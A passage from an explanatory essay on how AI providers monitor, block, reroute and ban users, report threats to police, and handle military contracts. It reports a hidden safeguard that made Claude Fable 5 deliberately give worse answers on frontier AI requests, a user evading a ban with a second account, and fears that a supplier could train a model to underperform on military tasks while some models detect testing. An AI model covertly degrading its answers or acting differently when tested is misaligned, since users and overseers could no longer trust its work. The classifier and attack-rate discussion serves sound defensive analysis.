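The software therefore worked as intended, and people at OpenAI reviewed the case. But she got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had released her name, according to The Canadian Press (2026). The ban may even have made her harder to monitor, because OpenAI did not know the new account was hers.

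OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. The provincial government says company representatives did not mention the account when they met its officials the day after the attack, at a previously scheduled meeting. The representatives asked for the RCMP's contact details a day later.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month, OpenAI promised to get better at catching banned users who return, strengthen its rules for contacting police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. It also said that it would have reported this case to police under changes it had already made, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The letter still referred to "an imminent and credible risk", so OpenAI may have changed how it applies the threshold more than the threshold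 itself.

Outsiders cannot judge either decision without seeing the conversations. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). She also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In October, The Canadian Press reported that OpenAI was contesting the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents.

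OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the eight deaths in February, and OpenAI's staff presumably see many violent conversations from people who never hurt anyone. But police could have investigated things a chat company can't see, such as the shooter's access to weapons at home, which CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, notes the authorities have been examining. That is a good reason for companies to report somewhat earlier than they would if they had to be sure from the text alone.

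### Choosing between two errors

A company that reports users earlier will also send police to people who have done nothing wrong. A crime writer might ask ChatGPT how a killer could enter a school unnoticed. A teenager might type that he wants to kill his teacher and forget about it within hours. OpenAI has defended a high threshold for reporting partly because a police visit to someone's home can be distressing. A visit from armed officers can also be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis.

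A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the user will kill someone, and *q* the chance that a police visit would prevent it. Let *M* be the harm of a killing, and *F* the harm of a needless visit. Reporting does more good than harm if:

p × q × M > (1 − p) × F

Suppose a killing is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a visit prevents one planned killing in five. The company should then report anyone whose probability of killing is above about 0.5%. At exactly that threshold, police would visit 200 harmless people for every dangerous one, and 1,000 for every killing they prevented. If visits prevented half of planned killings, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%.

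With these illustrative numbers, waiting for an "imminent and credible" risk may be too cautious if police respond well. Because this depends on the police response, a company needs to know what happens after it makes a report. In practice, the company would struggle to tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.01% risk, especially since most flags for rare dangers are wrong. The calculation also leaves out people who stop confiding in chatbots because they fear the police.

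A company has other options besides silence and a police report.

| Response | What it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model offers a crisis line | Help at once, without a human reader | The user may ignore it |
| A trained reviewer reads earlier chats | Distinguish a story from a plan | Exposes more private conversations |
| The company contacts a parent or trusted person | Get help from someone who knows the user | That person may be part of the problem |
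| The company bans the account | Stop the model helping with an attack | The user may return under another name |
| The company tells police | Let officers check for weapons and step in | Can frighten or endanger an innocent person |

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the user, which did nothing to help her or warn anyone near her. When a case worries staff but falls short of the threshold for telling police, a second opinion from someone trained to assess threats would probably be more useful than a ban.

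Legal pressure is pushing companies to intervene more. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over the shooting, and Cox mentions other lawsuits that partly blame several suicides on the sycophancy of 4o, an older OpenAI model.

The lawsuits over suicides concern what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI could improve ChatGPT's answers without reading more conversations or calling the police. Even so, a company probably faces more legal risk from a death it failed to prevent than from an unnecessary police visit, which gives it a reason to report too much. According to CIPPIC, Eby has called it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report such concerns. Rules set by an outside body could protect people from both over-reporting and under-reporting.

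### Do people hold back?

People may avoid sensitive subjects if they expect a human to read their conversations, as they may with automated screening. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Yet nearly half said they had discussed their health with a chatbot, and over a third said they had discussed their finances.

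The survey does not test whether privacy worries stop people talking, though this result might suggest that they don't. It left out anyone who avoids ChatGPT, and if Cox's source is right, most users don't expect a human reader. People who speak freely because they think nobody is reading might behave differently once they learn about Project Lily.

A provider could test whether knowing about human review discourages people from raising sensitive subjects by showing a clear notice about it to a random half of its users. It could then use software to compare how often each group mentioned subjects such as illness, debt and suicide. If the group that saw the notice asked about suicide less often, the provider would know that the notice had stopped some people from asking, and that those people were no longer being shown a crisis line.

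## Blocking answers, switching models and suspending accounts

Software handles most flags immediately, by refusing the request or passing it to another model. Few flags reach a human reader, let alone the police. If the problem continues, the provider may restrict the whole account.

### From a warning to a suspension

| Response | When it makes sense | What the developer's software receives |
|---|---|---|
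| Warning | The evidence is weak, or the developer may not know what its users are doing | Normal answers, while a person gets an email |
| Refusal | The prompt alone looks dangerous | An empty answer with a refusal code |
| Stopping mid-answer | The danger appears only in the answer | Part of an answer, then a refusal code |
| Switching models | The request is probably legitimate, but a stronger model could do damage if it is not | An answer that names the other model |
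| Slowing the account | The volume is suspicious, not any one request | Rate-limit errors |
| Removing a feature | Attackers are exploiting one function | Errors when a request uses that function |
| Suspension | Misuse is serious or keeps happening | An error for every request |

A mistaken warning does little damage, but a warning may not identify the user who prompted it. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company bases warnings to API customers on violations across their entire account. A developer with 5,000 users may therefore have to work out for itself which of them committed the violations.

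Slowing an account hinders attempts to copy a model, which require many exchanges, but it doesn't prevent the model from answering a single dangerous question. An account limited to 10,000 exchanges a day would have needed 41 years to make the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, although a determined copier would open more accounts.

Removing a feature affects customers who aren't suspected of misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's thinking, because distillers had used such edits to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic plans to apply the rule to everyone with future models and expects it to affect the custom integrations of a small number of customers.

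Refusals can also break software that checks only for errors. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives with the web's standard code for success, 200, and that the word "refusal" appears in a separate field that gives the reason the answer ended. Software that doesn't check this field will treat an empty answer as a finished one. If the model has already written something, Anthropic tells developers to discard it as incomplete.

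### How Claude switches models

Anthropic chose to pass Fable 5's flagged requests to Opus 4.8 because it considered an answer from a capable older model far better than a refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the current rules, which vary by subject.

| Category | Example | Who answers instead | Charge if blocked before any output? |
|---|---|---|---|
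| Cybersecurity | Building an exploit | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology | Virology or drug design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Infrastructure for training large models | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting reasoning | Asking for the model's private notes | No one | Yes |

In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user changes it back, so one flag can affect many later answers. Changing back may not help, because the original question is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flag pauses the conversation and they can reword the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

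API developers get model switching only if they set it up. They can let Anthropic choose the second model or name up to three themselves, and a marker in the response shows where one model took over. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic sends new messages in that conversation straight to the second model. To do this, it stores a hash of the conversation, not the text. These later answers carry no marker, so the developer's software should check the model's name every time. If the second model has reached its rate limit, the developer gets the original refusal, so a busy product needs spare capacity on both models.

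Anthropic charges customers for some of the requests its classifiers block. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million input tokens. If a researcher sends 100,000 tokens of scientific papers and a biology classifier blocks the request, she pays 80 cents without getting an answer from Fable, and an answer from Opus costs extra. Anthropic gives a credit so that customers don't pay twice to cache the same text. It says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose to charge in the categories with the fewest false positives.

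That reassurance depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic uses the term for flags on content outside a classifier's intended scope, and its biology classifier is meant to cover dual-use research, which could help or harm. If an honest virologist's question about such research is blocked, the block may therefore not count as a false positive, even though she doesn't get an answer.

Later versions switch less often. Besides the 85% cut in biology switches in August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Anthropic still warns that security work on any Fable model, including 5.2, will trigger frequent switches. It has also extended switching to some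 models below Fable, including Opus 5 and 5.5.

### Changes that users cannot see

At launch, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard that made it deliberately give worse answers to requests involving frontier AI development, rather than block them, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. At 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 3,000 weakened answers a day. Because the safeguard was hidden, the people who received them would have had no reason to seek a second opinion.

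In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected only to the hidden one. Anthropic soon agreed to pass flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8 instead. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

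Telling users about a switch lets them discount the answer or try another company's model. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may abandon a good idea because the model made it look bad. Tests for covert model substitution would struggle to detect the weakening, since the model the customer ordered still writes the answer.

ChatGPT users had made similar complaints in September 2025, when OpenAI began passing sensitive conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models temporarily for individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had first described the routing as a safeguard for "acute distress" but now applied it to any sensitive or emotional topic.

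Users could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One complained that the model menu had become "basically UI theater". In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber objected to paying for GPT-4o but being unable to keep a chat on it. OpenAI later explained that a "Used GPT-5" note sometimes appears under rerouted replies, as quoted in another thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

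Anthropic switches models to withhold abilities that could do damage, whereas OpenAI does so to give a distressed person a model that responds with more care. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. This is a good argument for rerouting someone in crisis but a weak one for rerouting a novelist whose character is grieving, and it does not explain why OpenAI at first left the switch unmarked.

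### A medical-research tool

Suppose a company sells hospitals a research tool, built on Fable, that searches and summarises papers and suggests experiments. A pharmacologist asks it how a peptide in snake venom lowers blood pressure and how she might alter the peptide to make a medicine. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and Anthropic uses this example to show how hard it is to separate helpful from harmful biology. Her question combines toxicology and molecular design, both of which Fable usually passes to Opus 5.

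If the developer has not set up switching to another model, a user whose answer is blocked may see a blank page. In an overnight job, the failure could be harder to notice. Suppose a tool screens 400 papers for a medical review and a classifier blocks its answers on 12 of them. If the software records an empty answer as "no relevant findings", the review will leave out those 12 papers, which are probably the ones about toxins. That could bias the review much more than losing 12 papers at random.

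With switching on, the user gets an answer, but two models may have written it. If the answer is appearing on the user's screen as it is written and a classifier stops Fable partway through, Opus continues from the text already there. If the software waits for complete answers, Opus starts over and Fable's part is discarded.

An innocent design choice can also cause refusals. Reviewers of medical studies have to justify including each trial, so a developer might ask the model to fill in a field called "reasoning". Anthropic's classifiers may flag this as an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning, and if they do, no other model will answer instead. Asking for a short explanation and the supporting evidence should avoid the problem.

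#### Unstable test results

The developer also has trouble measuring whether its tool is improving. If Fable answers a share F of test questions correctly, Opus answers a share O, and the system switches a share r of them, the expected score is:

score = (1 − r) × F + r × O

Suppose Fable answers 90% of a developer's test questions correctly and Opus answers 80%. If a classifier update cuts the share of questions switched from Fable to Opus from 30% to 5%, the score rises from 87% to 89.5%. If those questions are refused instead of switched, and the developer counts refusals as wrong, the score rises from 63% to 85.5%. The developer could easily credit the improvement to its own new instructions. Anthropic's August update to the biology classifier reached its own platform before the cloud resellers, so for a time the same test on the same model could give different results depending on where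 the developer bought access.

Professional testers also face this problem. When Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with other models, it gave Fable zero on OSWorld 2.0 tasks where safeguards intervened, but on most other benchmarks it let Opus finish such tasks. It acknowledges that the interventions probably lowered Fable's scores. UK AISI has added an option to Inspect, its testing software, that lets testers name a second model to take over from Fable. Published scores may not be comparable if the testers used different methods.

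#### Explaining a refusal to the customer

When the pharmacologist complains, the tool's support staff can see a category and perhaps a sentence saying that the request could enable biological harm. For some refusals, they never see either. They also do not learn which passage triggered the classifier, which may be in a paper the tool found rather than in her question.

The staff can investigate by removing the papers one at a time and resending the question each time. Each attempt that a biology classifier blocks costs money and counts towards the developer's rate limit. If the staff logged the request number, category and answering model for every question, they could at least tell her whether Fable refused, Opus replied or the tool failed.

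Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic started it with a small number of US organisations and had expanded it by November. The developer should ask whether approval would cover its customers, because Anthropic's equivalent programme for security work does not yet accept products in which customers prompt the model themselves.

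### What providers ask of developers

Providers expect developers to police their own users and can punish a developer that doesn't. One researcher who tries to misuse the medical tool could put access at risk for every hospital that uses it. A developer can reduce this risk by checking who its users are, screening prompts before sending them, and closing the accounts of people who break the rules.

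If a developer sends OpenAI safety identifiers so that one user's misuse does not cost everyone access, it should compute them with a secret key:

identifier = HMAC(secret key, account number)

HMAC, a standard method of hashing with a key, gives the same code for the same account every time, but nobody without the key can work out which account a code belongs to. If the developer changed the key every month, OpenAI could not link a person's requests across months, but any block on a bad user would also lapse when the key changed. A dishonest developer could also give a blocked user a new code, so the provider still needs a way to suspend the developer.

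Zero data retention (ZDR) puts more of this work on developers. OpenAI holds ZDR customers responsible for their users' compliance, but the safety alerts it sends them leave out the reason. The developer may then have the only record of what happened, which gives it a reason to keep the kind of log its own customers hoped to avoid. A sensible compromise is to keep text only from exchanges that the developer's filter or a provider's alert flags, and to delete it after a few weeks.

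### Bans and appeals

Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-ups from unsupported locations and breaches of its terms as grounds for a ban. A banned consumer can log in to fill out an appeal form, delete the account or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can request a review. Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than usual, which could be serious for a company whose product has stopped working.

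The number of bans has risen sharply. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to the January 2026 edition of its *System Trust and Reporting*. The July edition (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives those for the first half of 2025.

| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
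| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | About 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | About 3% | About 11% |

In 2026, Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day. The rising success rate of appeals could mean that it made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. The reversals amount to 0.4% of bans, but that figure leaves out mistaken bans that were never appealed. Many of the banned accounts were probably fakes whose owners would never appeal, but some people who had done nothing wrong presumably didn't appeal either. If Anthropic was wrong about 1% of the 11 million accounts that did not appeal, it wrongly banned another 110,000.

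An appeal also works only if the user knows what to dispute. A novelist suspended over a scene in a thriller could explain herself if the provider named the rule and the date of the exchange, but not if it told her only that she had violated its policy. Providers have some reason to withhold details from suspected criminals, who could use them to avoid detection next time, but that reason is much weaker when the ban concerns a billing dispute or an unsupported country.

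### Should providers hold this power?

Someone has to be able to stop misuse, and providers are a reasonable choice because they can see activity across customers, take the blame when things go wrong and can act quickly.

Providers do see more than any one customer. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes, in the case of the virology platform that Anthropic banned, that an individual biology request can look perfectly legitimate. But a provider often knows less than the developer about a particular user. The company behind the medical tool may know that the pharmacologist works at a university hospital with an ethics committee, while Anthropic may see only a question about venom. The provider's wider view is therefore a better reason to let it raise suspicions than to let it resolve them alone.

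Blame gives providers a reason to take misuse seriously, as British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI shows, but less reason to protect honest users. A provider that helps someone make a weapon faces a catastrophe, while one that delays a new medicine by refusing legitimate questions will probably never hear about it. Anthropic openly accepted this tradeoff when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. That may have been right, but a company with these incentives will tend to block too much.

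Speed is the most convincing of the three arguments, because a stolen key or an attack in progress must be stopped before a hearing could be held. But central control also lets an outsider cut off every user at once. In June 2026, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users on 12 June. Customers who had broken no rule lost access to Fable 5 until 1 July. The need for speed justifies blocking a request or pausing an account immediately, but not keeping the account paused without a prompt review.

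Providers can also change their rules. Anthropic, for example, says that the categories of refusal it charges for may change. Providers have to update classifiers as attackers adapt, and announcing each threshold in advance would help the attackers. That reason for secrecy does not apply to prices or appeal procedures, so developers can fairly expect notice before those change.

The most serious objection is that providers compete with their customers. According to Anthropic's documentation, the frontier AI category covers requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic defended the original hidden safeguard as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so AI would advance anyway and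 the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

Anthropic could sincerely believe that slowing its competitors makes the world safer, but it also has a financial interest in believing this. The safety classifiers would be easier to trust if the company enforced its ban on building competing models separately.

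A similar conflict could arise in medicine. Anthropic's protein designers have used Mythos 5 to find promising drug candidates for nine targets, and the company said in June that it was investigating them. Fable, meanwhile, passes most professional drug-design questions to a weaker model. There is no evidence that rivalry shaped the biology safeguards, and Anthropic has loosened them since launch. But a biotech company that wants the stronger model has to apply to a possible competitor for access, and presumably has to describe its research to do so.

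## Running a model where its maker cannot watch

A biotech company that does not want to describe its research to a possible competitor can avoid the provider's monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own machines or negotiating a private installation of a closed model. Both options keep its prompts away from the model's maker, but the company then has to do much of the provider's safety work itself.

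### What each option costs

When a company runs an open-weight model itself, the model's maker receives no prompts, account details or token counts, and cannot block requests or suspend the company's access. The model also stays the same until the company replaces it, which makes test results easier to compare over time. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company takes less work, but the host processes the company's text and may keep it.

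Users who run a model where its maker cannot watch mainly give up capability. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the strongest public closed models. A clinic summarising letters may never notice the difference, but someone looking for software vulnerabilities probably will.

Self-hosting can also cost more. Suppose the letter company sends 1,000 requests a day, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, to an API that charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The company pays about $675 a month. A server that can run a large open-weight model might rent for $10 an hour, or $7,300 a month running day and night. The company would need about 11,000 requests a day to break even, not counting the pay of anyone who maintains the server. A small model on a $1-an-hour machine would cost about as much as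 the API. All these prices are illustrative.

The US military's use of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, is an example of a private installation of a closed model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. Once Anthropic supplies the model to the military or a contractor, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To upgrade, the military has to replace the whole model, after it and its cloud companies test the new one. Anthropic also had to go through 18 months of vetting to get a security clearance for classified work. A government can justify that effort, but the letter company could not realistically get such an arrangement.

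| | Provider's API | Self-hosted open-weight model | Private installation like Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read prompts | Provider, within its terms | The company running it | Customer and its contractors |
| Who can change the model | Provider | The company running it | Customer, by installing a new version from the provider |
| Capability | Strongest public models | Some months behind | Strong, but upgrades wait for testing |
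| Who screens for misuse | Provider, often with the developer | The company running it | Mostly the customer |

### What a self-hosting developer must do

If the letter company hosts its own model, it needs a written policy before it can judge any screening software. The policy can be much narrower than Anthropic's because the company's product does one job. The tool should summarise clinical letters and refuse everything else, even requests for harmless computer code. The policy should also settle awkward cases, such as a letter about an overdose, which the tool must summarise.

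The company then has to choose a classifier and set its threshold. It should check whether the classifier reads prompts, answers or both, and test it on letters like its customers' own. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless letters, the chance of seeing no false positives in a test of *n* letters is:

P = (1 − f)ⁿ

A classifier with a false positive rate of 3% would still flag none of 100 harmless letters about 5% of the time, so a test of 100 letters with no flags is good evidence only that the rate is below about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need a test of about 3,000 letters with no flags. Clinics would have to agree to the use of real letters, and invented ones would be weaker evidence. The company also needs to test harmful examples, because a classifier that never flags anything would pass a test that uses only harmless letters.

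The company's logs may be the only record of an attack, and the company is responsible for protecting them. In a firm with two programmers, the one who reviews flags may also run the server, and could erase the evidence that they had opened a letter. Each programmer could at least check the other's access.

The company also has to notice when its classifier gets worse, which engineers call drift. For example, a new customer that treats tropical diseases could send letters unlike any in the original test. Checking a small random sample of unflagged exchanges each month would help, but it would not reveal an attacker who spreads work over several companies' services. A large provider might notice such an attacker.

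### Three tools from 2026

*HaloGuard 1.0*, the open-weight classifier built from a written constitution, comes in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories, which its developers used to generate training examples in 46 languages. In their tests on seven public benchmarks, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The smaller version also had the highest average F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, of any open classifier they compared, including some over 30 times larger. The larger version wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts.

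At a false positive rate of 4.3%, the letter company would get 43 false positives from 1,000 harmless requests a day. The rate for ordinary letters may well be lower, because some of the benchmarks include harmless prompts that look dangerous, but even a tenth of that rate would mean about four a day. HaloGuard's developers attribute most of the apparent misses to mislabelled benchmark examples, but someone independent should check this. HaloGuard also screens only prompts, so the company would need another classifier for answers.

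A ready-made classifier applies its makers' policy, which may differ from the developer's. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a method, RCV, that corrects the classifier's verdicts without retraining it. RCV adds two small probes that read the classifier's internal state. One estimates how likely a "safe" verdict is to be wrong under the developer's policy, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts. If a verdict is more likely wrong than right, RCV reverses it. The developer trains the probes on examples that people or a language model have labelled according to the developer's policy.

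RCV brought verdicts closer to the chosen policy in all six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets. In the best case, agreement rose from 78.7% to 92%. RCV caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe material that the original classifiers had missed. But false positives rose in some combinations, by up to seven percentage points, so a developer should measure both false positives and missed unsafe material before turning RCV on.

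The same probes can warn of drift without new labels. RCV counts how often they doubt a verdict and keeps a running total of the excess over the normal rate. A standard form of this test is:

new total = max(0, old total + x − k)

Here *x* is 1 for a doubtful verdict and 0 otherwise, and *k* is slightly above the normal rate of doubtful verdicts. If probes normally flag 2% of verdicts as doubtful and *k* is 0.03, the total tends to stay near zero. If the rate rises to 10%, the total grows by 0.07 per request on average and reaches an alarm level of 7 after about 100 requests.

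Sandoval and Topcu simulated ten attack campaigns, each using a category of harm absent from the probes' training data. RCV detected all ten, but typically only once attacks made up about 11.5% of traffic. At the letter company, that would be 115 requests a day, so someone who sent five would probably go unnoticed. After an alarm, the developer labels new examples and retrains the probes. This restored performance within a limited labelling budget in 79 of 100 trials.

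*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that arises when a developer puts probes on the main model. A server processes many users' requests together, and a request's place in the batch changes as others finish. If the software loses track, it could judge one clinic's letter by the evidence from another's. The paper's system, LMSM, keeps the evidence with the right request and holds back the text until it confirms that every required check has run. If a check fails, LMSM refuses the request.

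The developer writes rules about the model's internal features, activation patterns that often correspond to concepts. For example, a rule could trigger a refusal when features associated with hacking instructions exceed a threshold. One policy needed only 15 of the 163,840 available features. On the open model Qwen3-4B, a policy based on probes cut the success rate of attacks in a standard test from 39.4% to 3.3%, but raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sound risky from 0.8% to 3.1%. The server kept at least 96% of its normal speed.

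LMSM depends as much on keeping each request's data separate as on its probes. When the researchers removed the steps that do this, the server released 878 answers that the same policy would otherwise have refused. They tested only single requests, without conversation history, retrieved documents or tools, so LMSM is unproven for an agent that reads a company's email. They also did not test attackers who tailor prompts to evade a particular probe.

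HaloGuard is probably the easiest of the three for a small firm to start with, because it can run beside the main model. RCV requires labelled examples, and LMSM requires someone who can modify the serving software.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude Gov became the subject of a dispute over whether a provider may limit uses it cannot observe. Anthropic's commercial models can block requests, but Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic's contract banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical way to enforce either ban.

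In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

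The department objected to a supplier having power over military decisions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said it had told him that the military would need to call the company in real time for an exception. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

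In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. In court, Anthropic presented evidence that it could not do either, and the government did not rebut it. On 27 August, the California court ruled that although the department could choose another supplier, the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

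The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which a different court reviewed. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

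The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

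The evidence about remote access shows that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model the military is already running, but the company could in principle train the next one to perform badly at certain tasks. The military's tests might catch this, although some models can detect when they are being tested. Because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, this danger is a good reason to test every supplier's models but not to single out Anthropic.

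The think tank AFPI, which supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not have "a private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how to fight. But "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power, because the company could neither see whether the military was breaking the terms nor stop it from doing so.

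### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

On the day Trump acted against Anthropic, OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says OpenAI will run its models only in the cloud, control the safeguards, update the classifiers itself and involve staff with security clearances. OpenAI argues that these measures protect its limits better than a usage policy alone. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

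OpenAI's contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand today, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. Wording added on 2 March bans deliberate domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies. It also requires a new agreement before intelligence agencies such as the NSA can use the service.

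If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI is more likely to notice a breach than Anthropic was, but the military gives up some secrecy and lets its supplier change the safeguards while the system is in use. That control is closer to the power Michael feared than anything Anthropic had with Claude Gov. Classifiers may also struggle to enforce the limits, since a request to match names across two databases may not show whether the people are Americans or why the military wants to find them.

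Records obtained through a lawsuit show that the military also sought an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the signed contract, according to *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026). On 31 August, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That approval does not show how well the safeguards work in classified systems.

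Google accepted weaker control in April under a contract for classified use, according to press accounts. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reported that the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and that more than 600 employees had signed a letter to the company's chief executive.

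### Does monitoring matter if open models exist?

A criminal whom Anthropic blocks can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and carry on where no provider is watching. If most criminals do this, monitoring closed models mainly burdens honest customers, who lose privacy and face false positives.

The usual reply is that the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, which providers monitor. Blocking misuse there gives defenders time to prepare before open models catch up. Anthropic used its lead this way when it gave early access to Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. A few months may be enough to fix many software vulnerabilities, but defences against a new pathogen can take much longer, so the same delay may leave biologists less prepared.

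Attackers' behaviour supports the reply. Criminals stole keys to use Claude, and the operator of the banned virology platform returned within days, although both could have used open-weight models. They may have wanted Claude's convenience as much as its ability, but they evidently did not think the alternatives were as good.

Monitoring can also help when most attackers switch to open models. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider blocks 100 people who would otherwise have succeeded, 80 of them turn to an open model, and half of those succeed with it. Monitoring has still prevented 60 attacks. If the open model were as capable as the provider's, all 80 would have succeeded, and monitoring would have prevented only 20. Blocking therefore prevents fewer attacks as open models improve.

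Providers should reconsider each restriction when open models gain the ability it blocks. Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of requests to find vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Where those models include open ones, the block does little to stop a determined attacker, but it still forces a defender who wants to fix the vulnerability to find another tool. Checks for stolen keys protect the customer, so they stay useful however good open models become.

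## What the law requires, allows and can demand

Hardly any laws require AI providers to read their customers' prompts. But European and US rules require the largest providers to report serious harm, which is difficult without some records. Privacy law limits the records they may keep. Police, regulators and even strangers in a lawsuit may be able to get any records that exist.

### Must a provider monitor?

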